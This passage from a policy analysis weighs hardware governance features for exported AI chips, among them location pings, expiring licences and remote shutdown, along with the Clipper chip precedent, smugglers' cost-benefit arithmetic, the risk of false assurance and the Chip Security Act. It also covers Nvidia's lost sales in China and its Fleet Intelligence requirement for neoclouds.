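Both Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, gives a first-hand account. Matt Blaze was then a researcher at AT&T, the only company to make a full product with the chip. It worked like this:

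1. Two phones agreed on a new key for each call.
2. The chip encrypted a copy of that key with a second key, unique to the chip. It sent the result with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors.
3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
4. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number and give it to two government agencies. Each agency held one share of the chip's unique key, and the combined shares unlocked the call.

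Blaze noticed that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller's computer could try different strings of data until the chip accepted one that contained no usable key. The caller would then have strong encryption that the police could not unlock.

The flaw let callers escape the government's access but did not let strangers listen in, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy is wrong to say it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The US standards agency, NIST (1994), replied to Blaze that the system still met its basic aim of secure calls that police could lawfully tap. That was true for callers who left the chip alone, but criminals had the most reason to tamper with it. They could also have bought a different product, since the scheme was voluntary.

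Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum. The government would have needed to guard a growing database of secret keys, and anyone who stole them could have decrypted intercepted calls. The chip also made encryption expensive (AT&T's device cost more than $1,000) just as software was making it almost free. The government let companies export products with the chip freely while restricting other strong encryption, much as BIS later offered to exempt chips with governance features. By the end of the decade, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules.

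Police managed without Clipper. In the latest official figures available when Blaze wrote, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Chip smuggling is much better documented than the problem Clipper was meant to solve, so the case for acting against it is stronger than the case for Clipper was.

The history supports Nvidia's warning about central secrets, but a ping doesn't need a database like Clipper's. The verifier holds only public keys, which would be useless to a thief. This assumes the manufacturer keeps no copies of the private keys. Clipper is a closer precedent for operating licences, whose issuer must guard a valuable signing key for years.

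### What could an attacker do?

| Feature | New access | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply to a ping | Trusted servers can ask a chip to identify itself | Learn roughly where chips are, or make an honest owner look like a smuggler |
| Monitoring software | Nvidia receives data about each GPU's location and use | Learn where chips are and how busy they are; exploit bugs to attack the server |
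| Expiring licence | An issuer decides whether to renew | Forge licences, or block renewals so that chips stop as their licences expire |
| Remote shutdown | A signed command can stop a chip | Stop a very large number of chips at once |

The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm, replies that Nvidia's objections don't apply to a ping. The fund argues that a ping isn't a backdoor, because the software would be open to inspection and would use the same authenticated channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service. It also says a ping can't stop or slow a chip or reveal its computations, and needs no new hardware, unlike Clipper, whose design was partly classified. Transformer likewise finds that timing checks require neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

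These replies are mostly convincing, but CAIS Action Fund goes too far in suggesting that existing infrastructure settles the question of new vulnerabilities. New software can contain new bugs even when the hardware stays the same. Nvidia's release notes for version 1.3.0 of the Fleet Intelligence agent list a fix to prevent SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. The fix doesn't show that anyone exploited the bug. Still, a promise that software only reads data isn't enough, because a hacker may be able to make the software do something it wasn't meant to do.

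Privacy depends on how precisely the check locates a chip. CAIS Action Fund expects pings to place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 km. At the speed of light in fibre, this requires a round trip of no more than 0.8 milliseconds, so the server must be close to the data centre. A check that only rules out China could be much coarser and would reveal less to a spy. CAIS Action Fund also points out that companies already collect more revealing data, such as a GPU's power use, which can indicate when its owner is training a model. That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the existing monitoring, but it is also a reason to prefer a bare ping to a large monitoring system.

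A central record of chip locations would be an attractive target, and Nvidia's record will grow as foreign neoclouds join Fleet Intelligence. To keep it safe, Nvidia will need both the stronger physical security and the stronger cybersecurity that its chief executive promised the US Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026).

When a feature can stop chips, it matters a great deal how quickly an attack could do so. In a data centre with 50,000 chips, a hacker with a shutdown command could stop them all at once. If the chips instead had 90-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, a hacker who blocked renewals would stop about 560 chips a day. That could still stall a large training job on the first day. But if the owner always renewed with 45 days to spare, engineers would have at least 45 days to restore the renewal service before any chip stopped. With weekly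 licences, they would have less than a week.

A hacker who stole the key that signs licences could forge permissions, which would weaken export controls but not harm honest customers. That key alone would not let the hacker stop any chips from working. Theft of the key that signs firmware would be more dangerous, because the thief could sign an update that disables chips or spies on their users. This risk already exists without any governance feature, but owners can currently test an update before installing it or decline it. CNAS's module would not run outdated firmware, which addresses the concern about unpatched chips but takes away that choice. Requiring several signatures and a waiting period would reduce the danger but delay urgent fixes.

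### Which features survive the objection?

The risk of a backdoor is reason enough not to build remote shutdown into ordinary commercial chips. An expiring licence could also stop smuggled chips, without creating a command that a hacker could use to immediately stop everyone's chips. Foster's start-up check would also be less dangerous than remote shutdown, because chips that were already running would keep running. After a power cut, however, a data centre would need a valid licence for every chip before it could fully recover.

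Operating licences are harder to judge. For chips that serve hospitals or banks, the risk of an outage probably outweighs the benefit unless the licences last a long time and owners can renew them early. Under a treaty between rivals, the same risk might be worth taking, since the alternative could be to leave the data centres idle.

The security objection is weak against secure boot, attestation and confidential computing, which customers want anyway, and against a simple ping to check a chip's rough location. Some sites are too sensitive for even that check, but the Chip Security Act would let exporters use on-site audits for data centres without network connections.

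Nvidia has changed its position on location tracking. In August 2025 it defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, but the software will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia still rejects kill switches, so its remaining disagreement with CAIS Action Fund about security is mostly over who should be able to require location checks, and for which customers.

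## Must the safeguards be unbreakable to be worth deploying?

A smuggler who wants to defeat a location check or an operating licence has the chip and can work on it undisturbed for months, whereas a hacker who wants to misuse a kill switch has to find a way in from outside. People with physical access have repeatedly defeated the protections in commercial chips, so it would be rash to assume that nobody will ever break a governance feature. Whether a breakable feature is still worth having depends on how difficult and expensive it is to break and what the violator gains.

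### Two standards

Rohlf argues that a governance feature in an adversary's hands must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. Rohlf expects a state to find and exploit any flaw, and to spend far more on the search than anyone spends on unlocking iPhones. Flaws would also be harder to fix than in ordinary software, because the people holding the chips wouldn't want the fix. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research on these features, also call robust tamper protection essential, potentially even against states.

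On the economic view, a safeguard only has to make violations more expensive, slower or easier to detect, by enough to justify its own cost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes this view of firmware that requires a chip to get regular authorisation. Used alongside export controls, the firmware is meant to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security. Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that stopping all smuggling would be impossible, and that enforcement is meant to disrupt the large smuggling rings.

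CNAS agrees with parts of both views. In a January 2024 report, it said governance features are useful only insofar as they work against people actively trying to get around them, but that the defences needed depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to avoid detection, while an open one isn't deterred by being detected.

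As Ansari notes, RAND's report of the same month called for more research on keeping governance features secure when an adversary has the hardware. The report still proposed offline licensing.

### What does it cost to break the rules?

A violator comes out ahead if

N × G > F + N × A + P

where N is the number of chips and G is the gain per chip before any of the costs on the right. F is the one-off cost of finding a way to break the safeguard, A is the added cost of applying it to each chip, and P is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment times its cost.

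Suppose a smuggler buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and sells them in China for $45,000 each, for a profit of $15,000 per chip, or $150 million in total. The purchase price is realistic, because *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) records 56 restricted chips bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The profit is only an illustration.

| What the smuggler faces | Cost to the smuggler | Profit left |
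|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | None | $150 million |
| One $10 million break that works on every chip | $10 million | $140 million |
| $20,000 of extra work on each chip | $200 million | A loss of $50 million |
| A 40% chance of losing all the chips before the sale | $180 million on average | An average loss of $30 million |

For a smuggler with 10,000 chips, a one-time break that costs $10 million adds only $1,000 to the cost of each chip. If smugglers shared the break across the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates went to China in 2024 and 2025, it would add about $21. Even a safeguard that cost $100 million to break once would leave the smuggler with 10,000 chips a $50 million profit. A safeguard that anybody could defeat with $20,000 of work per chip would do more to stop the trade, because the smuggler makes only $15,000 on each chip before paying to break the safeguard.

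Rohlf makes the same distinction, and wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. The strict view is therefore right about flaws that work on every chip, which are cheap to exploit however hard they were to find. But that doesn't mean a feature has to be unbreakable, because the cost of attacking each chip and the chance of detection usually matter more than the difficulty of breaking the first one.

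A high one-off cost can still deter small operators. A smuggler who gains $15,000 per chip would have to move 667 chips to recover the cost of a $10 million break. Someone moving 56 chips would gain $840,000 and could not afford to develop a break, though they might buy one from a larger smuggler.

The manufacturer could also fix the flaw in new chips, so that each break works on fewer chips. If the smuggler moved 10,000 chips a year, the fix would have to arrive within about 24 days of the first shipment to make a break that cost $10 million unprofitable. That timeline is optimistic, because the manufacturer would first have to learn of the break, and the smuggler would have strong reason to keep it secret.

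### Would a higher cost end the trade?

In the table, $20,000 of extra work per chip ends the trade, but only because the price in China stays at $45,000. If the price rose 11%, to $50,000, the smuggler would break even. Buyers who can't get the chips legally might well pay that. A buyer with a fixed budget of $450 million would then get 9,000 chips instead of 10,000. To cut that to 5,000, the safeguard would have to add about $60,000 to the cost of each chip.

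An extra cost per chip can therefore work more like a tax than a ban. Nobody knows how much more Chinese buyers would pay, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is "unknowable" exactly how much smuggling the added costs of location verification would deter.

Smugglers would find it harder to pass the cost of a safeguard on to buyers if the safeguard made the chip itself less valuable. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) points out that under an operating-licence scheme, someone would have to repeatedly file false licence applications for a smuggled chip. If a random inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licences.

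In the earlier example, licences last 90 days and a chip has a useful life of five years. If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering the diversion at each renewal, a diverted chip would work for about 64% of its useful life on average. To a buyer who would pay $45,000 for a chip that lasts five years, and who values all those years equally, the diverted chip is worth about $28,900, which is less than the smuggler paid for it.

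So a small chance of detection can end the trade if it recurs often enough. But this result depends on the lock holding, and it probably overstates the loss, because a chip is most valuable when it is new. The inspections must also be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating objects off-site before the auditors arrive.

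The last row of the table requires someone to intercept the chips before the sale. Pings can't do this, because a chip in a crate doesn't reply. Once the chips are running in China, American officials can't easily seize them, and any penalty falls mainly on the middlemen and future orders.

Staggered delivery makes that late detection more useful. With ten batches of 1,000, a smuggler caught after the first would have made $15 million, which is only $5 million more than a $10 million break. With batches of 500, the smuggler would have made $7.5 million, which wouldn't cover the break. But a smuggler could reuse the break through a new shell company, and one whose break also fooled the location check could still make the full $150 million.

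### A company with something to lose

A legitimate company usually gains less from cheating than a smuggler, and has much more to lose. For example, an AI developer with 10,000 chips might gain $2,000 per chip, or $20 million in total, by hiding a forbidden training run. If breaking the safeguards cost $10 million, the developer would still make $10 million. But if exposure would cost it $1 billion in fines, lost customers and lost access to new chips, a 1% chance of exposure would, on average, wipe out that profit.

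Employees might report the cheating, so the company could tell only a few people it trusted. Ansari thinks such companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which manufacturers can in principle address with current techniques. For most companies, safeguards that show evidence of tampering, along with occasional inspections, would probably be enough.

Some companies would cheat anyway. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed, despite the risk to a very large business. An AI developer that expected to win a race by cheating might accept an even higher risk, because it would gain far more than $2,000 per chip.

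### A state with a laboratory

A state that wants smuggled chips for its military doesn't need to resell them at a profit. For the state, G is the strategic value of the computing power, which could be much more than $15,000 per chip. The United States also can't fine or imprison a foreign government, so P may be close to zero.

Ansari argues that it is economically implausible for even a highly capable state to modify thousands of chips one by one. This seems too confident. At $20,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $2 billion, which a major government could afford if it thought the chips were important enough.

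Skilled labour might be the tighter limit. If a specialist needed a full working day to remove the safeguard from each chip, 100,000 chips would take 400 specialists about a year. The delay would be useful to a rival, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. If a technician could remove the safeguard in ten minutes, the same job would take about eight people a year.

Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage a more serious threat from states, and the formula helps explain why. A backdoor added during design or manufacturing would reach every chip in a production run, so almost all of its cost is one-off.

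For companies and non-state groups, Ansari would require that circumventing the safeguards be more expensive than complying. For states, Ansari would require that an attack leave evidence someone can detect later, as in international nuclear inspections.

That second standard makes sense under a treaty, where inspectors can look for the evidence and the rival can respond to it. It offers little protection against a state running smuggled chips at home, because no American inspector will visit and the state has already accepted that it is breaking another country's rules. Against such a state, the lock has to withstand tampering, or at least take a lot of work to remove from each chip.

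### How strong must each feature be?

The same feature could be strong enough for one purpose and much too weak for another:

| Purpose | Main adversary | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating leads for investigators | Smugglers | Faking a location must be hard enough that many diverted chips fail the check |
| Checking companies' reports | Companies | Tampering must leave evidence that an inspector could find |
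| Allowing sales that are now banned | Smugglers, and states that buy from them | Removing the restriction must cost a lot for every chip |
| Verifying a treaty between great powers | States | A state laboratory must not be able to tamper with many chips unnoticed |
| Enforcing a treaty through the chips | States | The lock must hold even after a state decides to break the treaty |

A safeguard needs the least security when it is used to generate leads, because investigators still have other ways to catch smugglers if a lead is false or missing. AI Frontiers describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A location check could have shown investigators where to look while the shipments were still going out, even if it had revealed only that a few hundred chips had left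 India or had never come online.

The check does have to flag diverted chips more often than it flags legitimate ones. Suppose one legitimate chip in 1,000 fails by accident. A smuggler with 10,000 diverted chips who could make 99% of them pass would still have 100 failures, while investigators would expect only ten from an honest owner with as many chips. A smuggler who could make 99.9% pass would also have ten failures and would look just like an honest owner. CSET therefore includes security among its four criteria for a location method. It found that only pings and physical inspections met all four, and that every other method it reviewed fell short on security.

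A cheap, imperfect check is easy to justify because it only has to give investigators leads. By IAPS's estimate, several years of a software-only scheme would cost less than a smuggler earns from 67 chips at $15,000 each. Manufacturers and investigators would also have costs, but the check wouldn't have to disrupt much smuggling to be worthwhile.

The Chip Security Act sets a similarly modest standard. The version a House committee approved in March 2026, as quoted by Rehman, calls for reliable verification of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Rohlf's objection that a feature must be nearly perfect is therefore much weaker against this bill than against RAND's proposal to exempt chips from export controls. A broken feature does more harm if officials allowed the sale only because of it, since the buyer gains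 computing power that the ban would have withheld. If the sale would have happened anyway, officials are mostly back where they were before the feature was added.

Treaties require stronger safeguards than export controls do, because a state might gain a decisive lead by cheating and because both sides have to trust the result. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country imposing its own export controls doesn't need a mechanism that other countries trust. It can build the feature, test it in secret and accept a failure rate it considers tolerable. A rival giving up its own AI development in return for a signed report would also want to know the failure rate, and might reject one that an export official would accept.

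A second safeguard can make up for some of the weakness of the first. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and that governments should use several layers. If two independent checks each miss 60% of diversions, together they miss only 36%. But if both rely on the same key inside the chip, one break could defeat both. An inspector who counts the chips is therefore a better addition to a ping than a second piece of software. Under a new policy, Nvidia will combine the two by adding on-site checks to its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud companies, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

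CNAS proposed strengthening the safeguards in stages, matching their strength to their purpose. After the early firmware licences, the next chips would show evidence of tampering, which could be enough where inspectors sometimes visit. Later chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. CNAS wants substantial testing before officials rely on the features in riskier settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

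## Can a failed safeguard be worse than none?

If officials rely on a governance feature before anyone has tested it properly, they may not notice when it fails. A smuggler who can fool a location check has a strong incentive to keep that secret, so officials continue to receive reports that show no problem. If they believe those reports, they have false assurance, which is confidence in a safeguard that no longer works or never did.

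The Clipper chip could have had this effect. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the chip was repeatedly described as secure before Blaze showed in 1994 that callers could stop the police from decrypting their calls. Police who counted on reading Clipper calls would not have learned of the problem until they tried to decrypt one.

### Trusting the wrong number

Suppose an official oversees exports of 100,000 chips to a group of sites. Judging by comparable sites, buyers will divert 10% of them. She introduces a location check that she thinks misses 5% of diversions, but smugglers have learned to fool it, and it actually misses 95%. For simplicity, assume undiverted chips always pass, there are no other checks, and catching a diversion stops it.

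The 90,000 chips that were not diverted all pass. If the check worked as she believes, 500 of the 10,000 diverted chips would pass too, so a chip with a clean report would have a 0.6% chance of having been diverted (500 out of 90,500). In reality 9,500 diverted chips pass, so the chance is about 9.5%, barely below the 10% chance for any chip before the check.

Reassured, she triples exports to 300,000 chips.

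| Situation | Attempted diversions | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Failed safeguard, 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Failed safeguard, 300,000 chips | 30,000 | 1,500 | 28,500 |
| What she expects with 300,000 chips | 30,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 |

If exports stay the same, the failed safeguard does little direct harm and even stops 500 chips. The damage comes from the extra 200,000 exports, which give honest buyers 180,000 more chips and smugglers 19,000 more. Some governments might accept that trade, but she didn't know she was making it.

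If she wants to miss no more than the original 10,000 diversions, and buyers keep diverting 10%, she can triple exports only if the check catches at least two thirds of diversions. If the check misses 95% of them, she can increase exports by only about 5%.

A broken check might still deter smugglers who believe it works. But the diversion rate would have to fall from 10% to about 3.5% for the tripled exports to do no extra harm, and smugglers are likely to discover the flaw before she does.

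The official's one clue is the low number of alarms. Her check flagged 500 of the first 100,000 chips, and a working check would have flagged 9,500. But if she doesn't know the true diversion rate, she can't tell from the count whether the check is broken or is deterring smugglers, and she could easily take it as proof of deterrence.

### Looser rules

Supporters of governance features often want governments to make this kind of trade. In the original Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sponsors hoped the safeguards would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that location verification would let American companies export more chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says exporting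 advanced chips requires confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Officials can feel that confidence even when a safeguard doesn't work.

A later version of the bill has an awkward order of deadlines. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed by the bill's House sponsor (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend safeguards, along with any loosening of export rules for chips that have them. The department would have two years to study how people might tamper with the chips and what it would cost to get round the protections on a large scale. It could finish either task sooner, and a recommendation doesn't change a rule. Still, it could advise Congress on looser rules about 17 months before it had to estimate how easily smugglers could defeat the safeguards.

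The same mistake could hurt a state that holds back its own AI development because it trusts a rival's chips. In the first game described earlier, suppose the rival has a 40% chance of complying, but the state believes the chance is 90% because of signed reports. The state expects 2.7 from restraint and 1.9 from racing, so it holds back. Its true expected payoff is 1.2. Without the safeguard, it would have raced and had an expected payoff of 1.4.

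### Fewer inspectors

Even if exports don't change, a failed safeguard can also do harm by displacing a better one. Suppose inspectors were already catching 40% of diversions, so 6,000 of the 10,000 diverted chips got through. If their managers then cut the inspections because the new check seemed to make them unnecessary, 9,500 would get through, an increase of 58%.

BIS would have reason to investigate fewer chips. rebuilding.tech describes it as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and says location checks would let it concentrate on suspicious chips "while not worrying about chips that continue to provide consistent location data". That is sensible if the data are right, but the official in the example should be worrying about those chips. CNAS's plan to rely less on inspections as tamper-proofing improves carries the same risk. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington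 think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement.

This worry is about future budgets. In the short run, the bill would create pressure for a larger BIS budget, because the Congressional Budget Office expects the agency to need more staff.

### One flaw in every chip

Chips of the same model running the same firmware share their flaws, so once smugglers learn to exploit one, the share of diversions that a check misses could jump from 5% to 95% for the whole product line. Human inspectors make mistakes too, but a bribed inspector in Malaysia doesn't affect the reports from India.

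Of two checks that each miss 5% of diversions on average, one might miss a random 5% every year, while the other catches everything in 19 years out of 20 and nothing in the remaining year. With 10,000 diversions a year, both miss an average of 500 a year, but the second will occasionally miss all 10,000, and its reports for that year will show no diversions.

Some failures would spread more slowly. rebuilding.tech argues that a smuggler who wanted to fake location reports might have to extract the private key from each GPU separately, which would limit the damage to the chips whose keys had been extracted. A firmware bug that made chips sign false answers would have no such limit. Mistakes in approving the chips could also spread, because rebuilding.tech proposes a single approval for all identical chips.

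As a partial answer for operating licences, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes varying the design of the security blocks within each chip. An attacker who found a flaw in one design would still have to get past the others. This would help less if the flaw lay in something the blocks shared, such as the way the manufacturer loads their keys. The paper accepts that outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of its design, manufacturing and keys.

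### How could an overseer find out?

Even an insecure location check can give BIS useful leads, as AI Frontiers argues, as long as other checks stay in place and nobody loosens the rules because of it. Before relying on it for more than leads, officials need to know how much it misses.

Officials can start by treating clean reports as weak evidence. Suppose an official puts the risk of diversion at 10% before she runs a check. She is 90% sure that the check misses 5% of diversions, but allows a 10% chance that it misses 95%. A clean report then leaves a risk of 1.5%, nearly three times the figure she would get by ignoring her doubts about the check. If she thought the two miss rates were equally likely, the remaining risk would be 5.3%. Collecting more clean reports barely helps, because a trick that defeats the check once will probably defeat it again.

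Independent testers can reduce the doubt by trying to beat the check. If they staged eight diversions and the check caught all eight, she could be about 95% confident that it misses less than a third of diversions, which would be enough to justify tripling exports. To be equally confident that it misses less than 5%, she would need it to catch 59 in a row. The testers would have to vary their methods and be about as skilled as the smugglers, and they would have to start again whenever someone found a new kind of attack.

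CNAS wants the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to run mock attacks and pay bounties to people who report flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's chips. rebuilding.tech would make chipmakers prove that their safeguards work, for example by hiring independent evaluators. This would cost the government less, but the evaluators would be working for a company that wanted approval. Bounties would have to compete with offers from smugglers, who might pay millions for an exploit that worked on every chip.

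Random physical checks are the most direct way to discover what a location check misses. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections would be a useful supplement to pings, especially for follow-on enforcement. Inspectors who visit only chips flagged by a ping will learn how many alarms are false but nothing about the diversions that pings missed, so they also need to visit chips that passed. In the example, if inspectors looked for 30 chips picked at random from those with clean reports, they would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. If the check worked as the official believes, the chance would be only about 15%.

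The inspectors must also make sure that the chips are real. In the Supermicro case, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that smugglers shipped servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They allegedly used some for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, then prepared some of the same ones for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only counted boxes could have left more confident than before. Switching on a few servers and requesting signed replies from their chips would have exposed the replicas.

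### What do the proposals require?

CNAS and rebuilding.tech include several of these remedies, but Huizenga's bill text includes much less:

| Remedy | CNAS | rebuilding.tech | Huizenga's June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Mock attacks run by a federal agency | Suggested as one way for chipmakers to prove their case | A government study of tampering, but no required independent tests |
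| Bounties | Yes, and a public prize | Suggested | None |
| Physical checks | Inspections where needed | None required | "Periodic" audits, as one option |
| Looser rules tied to reliability | Gradual, after substantial testing | Only for certified chips, with certificates that BIS can revoke | Advice on looser rules, with no reliability threshold |

The bill matters most because it could soon become law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill.

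In November 2026, Rehman criticised the Chip Security Act for calling for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, unlike nuclear inspections, which include unscheduled visits. Audits are also only one of about four options, so the Commerce Department could choose pings and require no audits at all. Rehman admits having no legal experience and was reading the March committee version, but the criticism looks right, and Huizenga's June text still says "periodic". Under the June text, the department could make its visits unannounced, because it may verify a chip's location in whatever way it considers appropriate, but it wouldn't be required to.

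The June text also weakens a duty to report problems. In the March version that Rehman quotes, the department's final rule had to require reports to BIS whenever a safeguard failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been illegally diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. In June, Huizenga changed the wording so that the rule "may include" such a requirement. Even the March wording wouldn't have required a report about a diverted chip that passed its check.

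The Congressional Budget Office notes that BIS would have to report to Congress on how well the safeguards work. Those reports could help, but only if BIS tests the safeguards. If it just counts the chips they flag, Congress could draw the same wrong conclusion as the official in the example.

No version of the bill caps the share of diversions a safeguard may miss, or ties looser export rules to a tested miss rate. rebuilding.tech doesn't set a cap either, but its draft rule tells exporters to focus on avoiding false negatives, meaning diverted chips that don't appear to be in a restricted region. It also limits the damage from a failure by first lowering the export limit to 200 H100-equivalent chips a year. Certification only restores the old limit, so if the safeguards failed, a buyer would still get no more chips than the old limit allowed. rebuilding.tech designed this for the January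 2025 export rules, which BIS later said it would withdraw, but a government could use the same method with other limits. BIS could also revoke a certificate when it learned of a failure, though by then the chips would already be abroad.

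## Would chipmakers that ship the features lose sales?

The first chipmaker to ship a governance feature could lose business to those that don't, whether or not the feature works, because many foreign buyers would rather not own a chip subject to US government oversight. According to Transformer, Nvidia regards worries about backdoors and about tracking as the same problem, because both reduce overseas customers' trust and threaten its market share. Lost sales should also concern governments. Transformer describes the argument that if a mandate drove foreign buyers away from American chips, the safeguards would cover fewer of the world's chips.

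How many sales a chipmaker would lose depends on what else its customers could buy and whether other customers are waiting to take their place.

### Where could a reluctant buyer go?

Suppose the computing a foreign cloud company needs would cost $100 million on Nvidia's chips, $105 million from another American vendor, $120 million from a vendor in an allied country and $130 million from a Chinese one. The company would switch only if avoiding the feature were worth more to it than the price difference.

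| Who ships the feature | Cheapest alternative without it | Extra cost of switching | Who could take the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone | Another American vendor | $5 million | AMD or Google, for example |
| All American vendors | A vendor in an allied country | $20 million | Allied vendors, then Huawei and other Chinese ones |
| American and allied vendors | A Chinese vendor | $30 million | Huawei and other Chinese vendors |

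A defence ministry that feared an off-switch might well pay the extra $30 million to avoid one. A neocloud that only had to install free location software probably wouldn't, though it might pay $5 million. The market-share argument is therefore strongest when only one vendor ships the features. If all American vendors had to ship them, buyers would lose the cheapest way to avoid them, which is switching to another American vendor.

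Extending the rule to allied countries would change little now, because no vendor there comes close to Nvidia. It could matter more if one of those vendors began to advertise untracked chips. Some buyers might also object less to a rule that several governments share than to one that Washington controls. In 2025, Transformer described Huawei as still far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, so many buyers who wanted to switch to Chinese chips might not have been able to get enough of them.

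Nvidia acted alone in imposing its new requirement on foreign neoclouds, but as the market leader, it has less to fear than a smaller company would. The Chip Security Act would cover exports by every American vendor. Nvidia may now have a commercial reason to want a common rule, since it has accepted a burden its American competitors haven't.

### What happened to the H20 in China?

The best-known evidence for the market-share argument comes from China. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules.

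The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

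By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Kumar's *Nvidia's H20 chips under fire in China* cites a Reuters report that regulators also called in Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases.

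Chinese buyers had reason to take the summons seriously, even though a summons is not a penalty. In 2023 the same regulator opened a formal security review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and failed the company within two months. Geopolitechs says some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became very cautious about buying from it.

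However, Chinese officials had other reasons to discourage the H20. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and that the H20 was not even America's third-best chip. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that these remarks intensified an existing effort to move away from foreign chips. TechCentral.ie's *China puts restrictions on Nvidia following moves by Trump administration* (2025) also links them to pressure on Alibaba and ByteDance to cut or cancel their orders, with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon likely to benefit.

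The pattern of the guidance gives a rough way to separate these motives. A fear of backdoors would explain why officials were strictest about government and security work. It explains less well the pressure on ByteDance, whose main business is consumer apps, to cancel commercial orders. Wounded pride and a wish to support domestic chipmakers explain that better. Nobody can say how many H20 sales each motive prevented, so it would be wrong to attribute all the lost orders to location verification.

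Nvidia says the H20 had no governance features, so its case also doesn't show how a chip with them would sell. The regulator was reacting partly to a bill in Congress. This supports the claim that talk of tracking can damage trust abroad, but it also weakens the case for refusing to ship the features, because a vendor that refuses may still lose customers who expect its government to require them.

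The suspicion did not end Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips. When Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, foreign-policy experts doubted that China would let companies buy it, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Yet by August 2026 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The US had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese buyer.

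Nvidia told investors that H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, or under $890 million. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would stop shipping the licensed chips to China, the Chinese business outlet 财新网 reported in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia therefore has almost no legal AI chip sales left to lose in China, so any further losses from tracking would have to come mainly from buyers in other countries.

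### What do foreign neoclouds have to accept?

In December 2025 Nvidia presented what became Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". But in early November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced the requirement for all neoclouds outside the US, and these companies are to use the tool in BIS audits.

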